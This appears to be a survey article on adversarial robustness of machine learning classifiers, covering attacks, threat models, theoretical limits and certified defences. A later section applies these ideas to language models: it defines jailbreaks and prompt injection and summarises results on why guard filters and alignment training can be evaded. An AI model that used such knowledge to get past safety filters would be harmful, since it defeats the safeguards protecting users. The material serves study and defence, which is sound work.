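# Robustness of machine learning classifiers to adversarial and corrupted inputs, and what it means for language model security

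## Basic terms of classifier robustness

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, security companies to detect malicious files, and language model developers to block harmful requests. Most classifiers today are built with machine learning, in which an algorithm fits the classifier's rules to a large collection of labelled examples. Such a classifier can do very well on ordinary data and still fail when an attacker alters an input slightly, when noise or fog degrades it, or when someone has tampered with the training examples. Robustness is the ability to keep giving correct answers under these conditions. Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on such systems and of defences against them.

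### Classifiers, losses and gradients

The parts of a classifier are easy to see in an early spam filter. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes two common types of filter as a set of word weights and a threshold. Words more common in spam have positive weights, and words more common in legitimate mail have negative ones. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and labels the message as spam if the total exceeds the threshold. The weights are the filter's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A classifier is linear if it only multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A neural network also turns an input into scores, but through several layers of such sums with a nonlinear step after each.

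Training requires a numerical measure of error, called the loss, which is small when the classifier favours the correct label and large when it favours a wrong one. The gradient of the loss gives, for each number the loss depends on, the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. The training algorithm repeatedly computes the gradient with respect to the parameters and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

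An attacker can run the same procedure in reverse. As the security researcher Nicholas Carlini explained in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attacker leaves the parameters alone, takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and changes the input to increase the loss. In Carlini's words, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Ordinary software has no gradient that leads to its bugs, so people have to find them one by one.

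### Altered inputs, degraded inputs and tampered training data

Researchers use "robustness" for three different problems. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a classifier get it wrong. Natural corruption is degradation that nobody aimed at the model, such as noise, blur, fog, compression or typing errors. Poisoning is tampering with training data to change what a model learns. An attacker can use poisoning to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, gives the example of a classifier that reads a stop sign carrying the trigger as a speed limit sign.

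The older spam literature uses these terms more loosely. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) applies "poisoning" both to words that a spammer adds to get one message through and to junk mail that corrupts the filter's later training. Only the second is poisoning in the sense used here.

Deliberate changes to an input do far more damage for their size than accidental ones. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the two on images of handwritten digits. With random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, a network still classified 51% of them correctly. It classified 0% correctly after changes about one sixteenth as large that were computed to fool that particular network.

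Random testing is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, a fault that a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing. But if a strong attacker cannot make a system fail, that is good evidence that random changes to its input will not either. This holds only for the kind of change the attacker was free to make. Resistance to tiny changes in pixel values is little evidence of resistance to fog, which changes them a great deal.

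### Threat models

Any claim that a classifier is robust needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, the claim is either impossible or trivial to refute, because an attacker without limits could rewrite the model's parameters.

An attack is untargeted if the attacker wants any error at all, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular error. In malware detection, the attacker usually wants a malicious file to be classified as harmless and has little use for the opposite error.

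Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about it, including its parameters. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, sometimes with a limit on the number of queries. Biggio and Roli describe a gray-box setting in between, where the attacker knows the type of classifier and the features it uses. The attacker trains a substitute on similar data and tests attacks on it. They also note that even a black-box attacker knows something about the model. For example, anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and can guess what the training images looked like.

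Carlini and colleagues recommend testing under white-box access. This follows a rule cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century, that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows its design. A defence that survives a white-box attacker will also survive a black-box one, but the reverse does not follow.

### Budgets, norms and 8/255

Attackers are usually limited in how much they can change an input. The largest change allowed is called the perturbation budget, written ε. The attacker may replace the original input x with any x′ whose distance from x is at most ε.

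Two definitions of that distance are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a colour pixel has three of them, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 8 levels becomes 8/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image at once by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite this budget as typical of the field's early and simple threat models.

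A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If an attacker changes every value by the full 8/255 that the ℓ∞ budget allows, the change has an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would also let the attacker change just three values from their minimum to their maximum, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. A robustness figure therefore cannot be interpreted without its norm, and figures under different norms are not comparable.

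Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its clean accuracy was 98.4%. Its robust accuracy was 1% under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, which visibly changes the digits but leaves them easy for people to read.

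For a linear classifier like that one, the worst possible change is easy to calculate. For a neural network it usually is not, so researchers run the best attack they have. The accuracy they measure is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst possible change, because a better attack may lower it. Biggio and Roli also advise against relying on one budget. They plot accuracy against an increasing budget, because a classifier that leads on clean data may fall behind others as the budget grows.

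### How small changes add up

The collapse from 98.4% to 1% has a simple arithmetical explanation, which Goodfellow and colleagues set out for linear models. Suppose the classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, x the list of pixel values and b a constant, and chooses between two labels according to whether the score is above or below zero. If the attacker adds a change η to the image, the score moves by w·η. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker's best choice is to raise every value that has a positive weight by ε and to lower every value that has a negative weight by ε (or the opposite, to push the score down). In symbols, η = ε·sign(w). Each value then contributes ε times the size of its weight, and all the contributions point the same way. With n values and an average absolute weight of m, the total shift is

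ε × m × n.

For the 32×32 colour image, with an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, this gives

8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

Each value contributes only about 0.0003, and a viewer would be unlikely to notice the altered image. Yet an image that scored 0.48, safely on one side of the boundary, now scores −0.48. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, its confidence in the original label drops from 62% to 38%. (Values already at 0 or 255 cannot move further outwards, so on a real image the shift would be slightly smaller.)

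Random noise has little effect because most of the contributions to the same sum cancel. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.01 and each value independently moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, the typical shift is about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller than the attacker's.

The shift grows with the number of input values, provided that the average weight does not shrink as inputs get larger, which the arithmetic does not guarantee. The example proves that a simple model can be fragile if it has many input values, but not why deep networks are vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, since their designers build them that way to make training easier. In support, they showed that a one-step attack derived from this linear view takes little computation and reliably fools these networks. *A Boundary Tilting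 Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as the generally accepted one.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Spammers were exploiting this weakness before anyone wrote down the formula. Biggio and Roli date the research field to 2004, when *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who incurs a small penalty for every word added to a message. In one collection, a standard filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. Once the spammer could add up to 20 well-chosen words to each, it missed all 481. A filter that anticipated this strategy missed only 93, but the test made the favorable assumptions that each side knew the other's penalties and that the spammer did not respond to the new filter. When the game ran for several rounds, the two sides never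 reached an equilibrium.

Adding words to spam helps it pass a filter only if the words are well chosen. At a conference at MIT the same year, Graham-Cumming reported that adding random words to a spam message got only 0.04% of the altered messages delivered. Lowd and Meek found that random dictionary words even made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. A spammer who chose words by comparing public collections of spam and ordinary English could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. A spammer who could also send test messages to the filter needed only 30 words.

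All of these filters were linear or close to it, and for some years researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. In early 2013 one team tried to evade a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and succeeded with only 0.025% of the files. This low rate had more to do with the attack, which suited linear classifiers, than with the detector. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first published in 2013 and posted online later, used gradients instead and evaded nonlinear classifiers as well. The attacker could only add content to a PDF, because removing content tends to break the file. Against a linear detector, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, but only because the attack stalled in large regions where the gradient was nearly flat. The attack worked much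 better when the researchers also steered the altered files towards the features of legitimate ones.

Szegedy and colleagues arrived at a similar method in the same year while trying to understand what image networks learn. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected to see changes to the objects or the background. Instead, the altered images looked the same as the originals, but a leading network of the time labelled them "ostrich" whatever they depicted. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on separate data. An attacker could therefore fool a model without having access to it, and the flaw could not be an accident of a single training run.

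### Why resisting small perturbations is not enough

After 2013, many papers proposed defences against small changes to images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that these defences did not correspond to any specific security problem. Real attackers rarely have to start from an image that someone else has picked or make their changes invisible. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automated copyright check, but can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers know the stream is illegal and only want to see the fight. A malware author can rewrite a program completely as long as it still does its damage. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 might fail against both attackers.

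Carlini and colleagues accept that small budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a test. An attacker with more freedom can normally make all the small changes too, so a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. Small budgets also let researchers state a defence's claims precisely and check them. Resistance to small perturbations is therefore necessary for security but not sufficient. Calling it necessary assumes that the real attacker can make the small changes in question. The author of a malicious PDF who can add content but not remove it cannot make all of them.

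### Where language models come in

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. Two kinds of attack on these models come up throughout the literature. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user, acting as the attacker, writes to get the model to do something its developer tried to prevent. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against the purpose of its user, who is usually the victim.

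Definitions of robustness developed for image classifiers fit attacks on language models badly. Rando and colleagues point out that a budget, or limit on how far the input may change, makes sense for images because the correct answer depends on the input: turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an attack. A harmful answer is a failure whatever the prompt was, so there is no natural limit on how far the prompt may change. There is also no formula for "harmful" from which to compute a loss, and because text is made of discrete tokens, an attacker cannot change it by tiny amounts as they can a pixel. Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that people still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said that text might be easier to defend than images, because a prompt has far fewer dimensions to manipulate,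 but expected it to be much harder to tell whether a defence had worked.

The older problem of classifier robustness applies directly to guard classifiers, which check a language model's inputs or outputs and block harmful ones. Like a spam filter, a guard classifier has a fixed set of labels, a loss that its developers can write down, and two kinds of error to balance, since a guard that blocks too much makes the model useless. Its attacker, much like a spammer, can reword a request in any way that keeps its content. The developers still have to decide which examples count as harmful, and no ε defines how much rewording is allowed. They can, however, limit what an attacker learns from trial and error. In Lowd and Meek's experiments on spam filters, attackers had to add 150 words without such feedback and 30 with it.

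## Theorems on the cost and limits of robustness

A defence may fail because its designers made a mistake, or because no classifier could have done better. Testing cannot distinguish these cases because it covers only the defences that someone has built. From 2018, researchers therefore tried to prove limits that hold for every classifier or every training method. Each proof assumes a simplified model of the data, so its relevance depends on how closely real data resemble that model.

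### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Image classifiers trained to resist attack are usually somewhat less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary models of similar design and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructed a task in which such a loss is unavoidable.

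Each example in the task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. Suppose that p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. One weak feature alone predicts the label correctly only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for high clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

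Now give the attacker an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, here 0.06. The attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label, and the average now has a mean of −0.03y. The weak features look exactly as they would in an example of the opposite class. The first feature, which is +1 or −1, hardly moves. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, against this attacker, any classifier with a clean error of at most δ has a robust accuracy of at most

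p/(1 − p) × δ.

For p = 0.95 the fraction is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so a classifier with 1% clean error has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

The proof rests on the examples in which the two kinds of evidence disagree. In clean data, the first feature contradicts the weak features 5% of the time, and the weak features are then the ones that match the label. A classifier with 1% clean error can follow the first feature in at most a fifth of these cases, because a fifth of 5% is 1%. Under attack, the weak features always indicate the wrong label, and the first feature contradicts them 95% of the time. These attacked examples are statistically identical to the clean ones in which the evidence disagreed, so the classifier again follows the first feature in at most a fifth of them. A fifth of 95% is 19%. In the other 5% of attacked examples, all the evidence indicates the wrong label, and the classifier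 gets them wrong too. (If it made some of its clean errors on examples where the evidence agrees, its robust accuracy would be lower still.)

More training data would not help, since the proof does not depend on the training set. A classifier that uses only the first feature reaches this bound, with clean and robust accuracy both at 95%. Raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% lowers the ceiling on robust accuracy from 95% to 19%. Tsipras and colleagues also showed that ordinary training of a standard linear classifier produces high clean accuracy but robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training produces the classifier that uses only the first feature.

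*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the altered inputs in this task are not proper adversarial examples under its definition. The objection has some force, because after the attack 10,000 features are typical of the opposite class, and even a statistician who knew the exact distribution would almost always assign the input to that class. The classifier is wrong only if the input keeps its original label no matter how the attacker changes it. This rarely matters for photographs, because people still see the same object within the usual limits on perturbation size.

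### Whether real images are like this

The conflict arises because the two classes overlap once the attacker has moved their inputs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether the classes in four common image datasets are close enough for this to happen. For each dataset, they measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images with different labels.

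| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for the last two datasets exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 out of 255 brightness levels in at least one pixel value, while the attacker may change each value by at most 8.

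Yang and colleagues then proved that separation of this kind makes perfect robustness possible. Suppose that any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that the classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, the image is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label does not change. The proof assumes knowledge of every image that could belong to each class, so it shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists but gives no practical way to train one. Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off seen in practice to current training methods and conclude that it is not intrinsic to image classification.

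That conclusion goes further than the measurements allow, because the theorem requires the whole distribution to be separated and the measurements cover only a finite sample. A sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though accuracy and robustness do conflict in that task. With 10,000 weak features, two examples from opposite classes will almost always differ by more than 3 in at least one of them, far more than the perturbation budget of 0.06. Human vision is better evidence that robust and accurate classifiers of photographs exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because those models use fragile features that people ignore. If so, gaining the last few points of benchmark accuracy could still reduce robustness. Nobody has proved that the conflict occurs in natural photographs, and the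 separation result does not rule it out.

### How much data robust training needs

Even where a robust and accurate classifier exists, finding it may take far more data than finding one that is accurate only on clean inputs. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for two classes that form round clouds of points in d dimensions, centred on θ and −θ. The coordinates of θ have a typical size of 1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4). A single labelled example is enough to train a classifier with at most 1% clean error. For robustness to ℓ∞ changes of size ε, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to ε²√d, up to a logarithmic factor. With fewer examples, no learning algorithm can produce a classifier that does noticeably better under attack than guessing.

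The simplest learning rule, which multiplies each training example by its label and uses the average as the classifier's weights, shows where the gap comes from. After one example, these weights are mostly noise. This does little harm on clean inputs, because the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in the input and their products mostly cancel. But an attacker can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the linear example of Goodfellow and colleagues, and the noise makes that sum very large. Averaging over n examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, and shrinking it enough for robustness takes about ε²√d examples. Since √d is about 55 for a 32×32 colour image and 388 for a 224×224 one, robustness would need seven times as much data for the larger image, while one example would still be enough for clean accuracy.

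The size of the gap depends heavily on the distribution. In a second model, every input value is −1 or +1, much as most pixels in a scanned digit are black or white. Linear classifiers again need many examples to become robust. But one example is enough if the classifier first rounds each value back to −1 or +1. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness has been much easier to achieve on handwritten digits than on photographs.

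Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that, in the model with two clouds, the additional examples do not need labels. They trained a classifier on the few labelled examples, used it to guess labels for a large unlabelled set, and trained a second classifier on the guesses. Many guesses are wrong, but more are right, and with enough data the average points close to θ. The second classifier has at most 0.1% robust error with no more labels than clean accuracy requires. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar theorem.

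With enough unlabelled data, robust training thus needs no more labels than standard training, but it still needs more data in total. The number of unlabelled examples that suffices in the proof is 72 times the number that suffices with labels, and it is higher still if some of them are irrelevant to the task. However, unlabelled images are much cheaper to collect than labelled ones, and real labels may add little. When Carmon and colleagues replaced guessed labels with true ones on the house-number images, robust accuracy rose by at most one percentage point.

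### Adversarial examples from high-dimensional geometry

A third group of theorems starts from the shape of the space the inputs occupy, without reference to features or training. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a task in which a classifier must identify which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. A perfect classifier exists, since it only has to measure the point's distance from the centre.

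"Adversarial Spheres" proves that if a classifier makes any errors on the inner sphere, almost every point on that sphere is close to an error. In n dimensions, with an error rate of μ, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 500 dimensions and 1% error, that is about 0.10, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart. The errors are this close because nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near any given equator. Errors are farthest from other points when they form a single round cap, and even that cap reaches almost to the equator.

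To double the distance to 0.21, the classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about two in a million. One network that Gilmer and colleagues trained made no errors on 20 million random points, but their attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. On this task, adversarial examples are a consequence of ordinary test error. A classifier can become much more robust only by becoming far more accurate, so the conflict between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues proved does not arise here.

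Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images, treated as points in a cube whose n coordinates run from 0 to 1. They assume that the images of a class are not packed too densely: nowhere is their density more than U times what it would be if they were spread evenly over the cube. Take any classifier, and any class to which it assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an image that the classifier labels differently, with probability at least

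1 − U × exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

If the images filled the cube evenly, U would be 1, and a change of length 1 would be enough for 99.97% of them. That change would be tiny, since the cube's diagonal for a 32×32 colour image is about 55.

Real images do not fill the cube evenly, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. If every value in a class's images merely stayed within half of its range, U would be at least 2^3,072. The theorem would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, roughly ten times the longest change that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits. The formula also guarantees nothing when applied directly to that ℓ∞ budget, even for U = 1.

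Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the question in their title ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance. They also found that classifiers of small photographs were far easier to fool than classifiers of enlarged digits, even though the two kinds of image have almost the same number of input values (3,072 and 3,136), so a large number of pixels is not in itself the cause. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites a later proof that classifiers can avoid adversarial examples if each class occupies a small enough region.

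### Limits on aligning and filtering language models

None of these theorems applies directly to language models, because they all measure an attack by the distance between the original and altered inputs, and prompts have no natural limit on that distance. Work on language models uses probability or computing time instead.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study alignment training, which makes unwanted behaviour less likely. They treat the model as a weighted mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one, and assume that the two remain statistically distinguishable however long the text becomes. Text in the prompt can then shift the weight from one component to the other, so if training leaves a behaviour with any probability above zero, some prompt will bring it out. The sufficient prompt length grows with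 the logarithm of the behaviour's rarity, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed amount to that length.

Experiments with a Llama 2 chat model, released by Meta in 2023, fitted the predictions. But no one can extract the supposed components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used specially trained models as stand-ins for them. They leave open whether real models are mixtures of this kind. The theorem does not rule out several defences. Limiting prompt length could help, as could removing a behaviour completely, if anyone could do that. The theorem also does not cover a separate guard classifier, because the proof concerns only what the model would write, not whether anything blocks it.

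*LLM Censorship* (2023) distinguishes filtering by form, such as blocking particular strings, from filtering by meaning. It argues that filtering outputs by meaning is impossible in general, because a model that follows instructions can express the same content in too many ways, and that the problem can be undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. A user might also assemble something forbidden from parts that are each permitted. The paper concludes that developers should treat filtering as a computer security problem, in which they control and reduce risk, and should not expect better classifiers to solve it. A filter may still be right on nearly all the requests it receives, because undecidability concerns all possible inputs.

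The most detailed result is in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), which proves that no efficient prompt filter can protect some language models. For these models, some harmful prompts look the same as innocent ones to any filter that runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes that there are cryptographic puzzles that take a set amount of computing time to solve, with no shortcuts, and that the filter's designers can query the model but cannot see inside it. Ball and colleagues designed the model for the proof, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They answer that contrived weaknesses have mattered before, as in 2016, when an attacker used a flaw once considered theoretical to steal more than $60 million through Ethereum, a blockchain platform.

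A second theorem covers filters that read the model's answers. Such a filter can fail even if it has more computing time than the model, but only in a setting where harm is itself hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues note that if harmful answers are easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build. How well a filter can work therefore depends largely on the type of harm. Usable instructions for making a weapon are probably easier to recognise than a business plan that quietly disadvantages certain customers.

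Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that access to its internals is necessary. This is a serious obstacle for an outside auditor of a proprietary model. A developer guarding its own model is in a better position because it can give the filter access to the model's internal computations, and can use a filter about as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues doubt that such a powerful filter would be useful, since a trusted one could simply replace the model. But a system trained only to recognise a few kinds of harm could not replace a general assistant. Their theorems rule out a guarantee that works for every model, but they don't establish how often a filter must fail on a particular model or limit how much work it can force an attacker to do.

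## Certificates for individual predictions

The theorems above apply to whole families of classifiers. A certificate is a proof that no change to a particular input within a stated budget can alter a particular classifier's prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and for which researchers have found a certificate.

### Surviving attacks and ruling them out

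Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, because a proof rules out every attack within the budget, including ones nobody has tried.

These two figures can differ widely. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) used adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the network classified 41.99% of the test images correctly against AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks. They then gave a leading verification program up to 1,000 seconds for each of ten images, and it could not prove the network robust on any of them. AutoAttack had defeated the network on more than half of all test images, so a proof was possible for perhaps four of the ten. The network may well be robust on those four, even though the program found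 no proof.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid this difficulty by building a new classifier whose robustness is easier to prove. They start with any existing classifier, the base classifier, and add random noise to every value of the image, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that the base classifier is most likely to give to such a noisy copy. (An earlier version of the idea, PixelDP, relied on differential privacy for its proof.)

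Let p_A be the probability of the most likely label and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose that σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An attacker who stays within this radius could change a single value by up to 163 of 255 levels, or all 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image by nearly 3 levels each. The noise itself is much larger, with a typical length of about 28.

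The proof considers the worst possible base classifier. When an attacker moves the image, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among all classifiers that give label A to 90% of the original cloud, the one whose share of A labels falls most has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. For this classifier, a move of length s reduces the share of copies labelled A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ). With σ = 0.5, a move of 0.3 leaves 75% and a move of 0.64 leaves half, beyond which the answer can change. The proof assumes nothing about how the base classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size.

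Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate, A.
2. Classify another 100,000 copies and count how many receive label A.
3. Calculate a lower bound for p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. Use one minus this bound in place of p_B.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return label A and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

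If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies receive label A, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks from 0.641 to 0.632. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. The number of copies also limits the radius, which cannot exceed about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 receive the same label.

This takes a lot of computing. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 such images would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the time by almost a factor of ten by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation based on a simplified model of the network.

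Predicting without a certificate takes less computation. With 100 copies, each prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also force the classifier to abstain often by making the vote close, even within the radius where its answer provably cannot change.

### Adding a denoiser

The base classifier has to recognise images under heavy noise, which ordinary classifiers do badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes two later methods that made it possible to use existing classifiers. In 2020, a team led by Hadi Salman placed a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of the classifier. In 2022, a team led by Nicholas Carlini used a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models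 can already remove noise, because they generate images by removing it step by step. Carlini's team had the model remove all the noise in a single step, which is faster and prevents errors from building up. The proof still holds, because a denoiser followed by a classifier is itself a base classifier.

Denoising leaves some error. If the diffusion model estimates the noise wrongly, the cleaned image differs from the original by σ times the error in the estimate, and the classifier receives an image unlike those it was trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues searched for the noise that caused the most harmful errors and trained the classifier on the resulting images. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with the first column of results from Cohen and colleagues and the other three from Hedayatnia and colleagues.

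| ℓ2 radius | Smoothing without denoiser (2019) | Diffusion denoiser, pretrained classifier | Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | Training on the most harmful noise (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13% | 22% | 29% |

The 2025 test used only 100 images, so sampling error alone could move the 74% by almost nine points in either direction. The later systems also used a more modern classifier, so the denoiser explains only part of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, where the methods shared one network design, a pretrained denoiser and classifier raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 only from 43.0% to 45.2%. Fine-tuning the classifier raised it to 57.0%, and the 2025 method raised it to 62.8%. An older method without a denoiser, which trains the base classifier on adversarial examples,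 reached 63.4%. The denoiser helps more at larger radii. At 1.0, the 2025 method certified 46.6% and the older one 39.6%.

### Interval bounds and complete verifiers

Other methods prove that the network itself is robust around a given input, without a vote. The simplest is interval bound propagation. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each input value lies between x − ε and x + ε. From these ranges, a program calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit in the first layer can take, then does the same for each later layer, up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for any other, no attack within the budget can succeed.

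The calculated ranges are often too wide because interval arithmetic ignores how the units' values depend on each other. Suppose an input value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units each copy it, and the output is the first unit minus the second plus 0.1. The output is always 0.1. But interval arithmetic includes impossible cases, such as the first unit being 0.4 while the second is 0.6, so it returns a range from −0.1 to 0.3 and fails to prove that the output is positive.

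A complete verifier would settle the question, given enough time. When its bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately. In the example, dividing the input range into four equal parts puts the output between 0.05 and 0.15 for each part, which completes the proof. In a large network, the number of cases can grow exponentially. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

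Researchers therefore train networks to be easy to verify. In certified training, they compute the loss from the worst scores that the interval bounds allow, so the network learns to keep those bounds narrow. Interval bounds are looser than those from other methods, but Melis and colleagues note that training with them produces better networks, possibly because tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise. Most recent methods combine the interval-bound loss with adversarial training.

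The resulting networks are much less accurate than the best networks without certificates. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists a certified CIFAR-10 network from 2020 with a clean accuracy of 44.73%. Its robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 is 32.64% when measured with AutoAttack and is proven to be at least 32.24%, so a better attack could lower the measured figure by at most 0.4 points. The leaderboard's top entry, which has no certificate, scores 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack.

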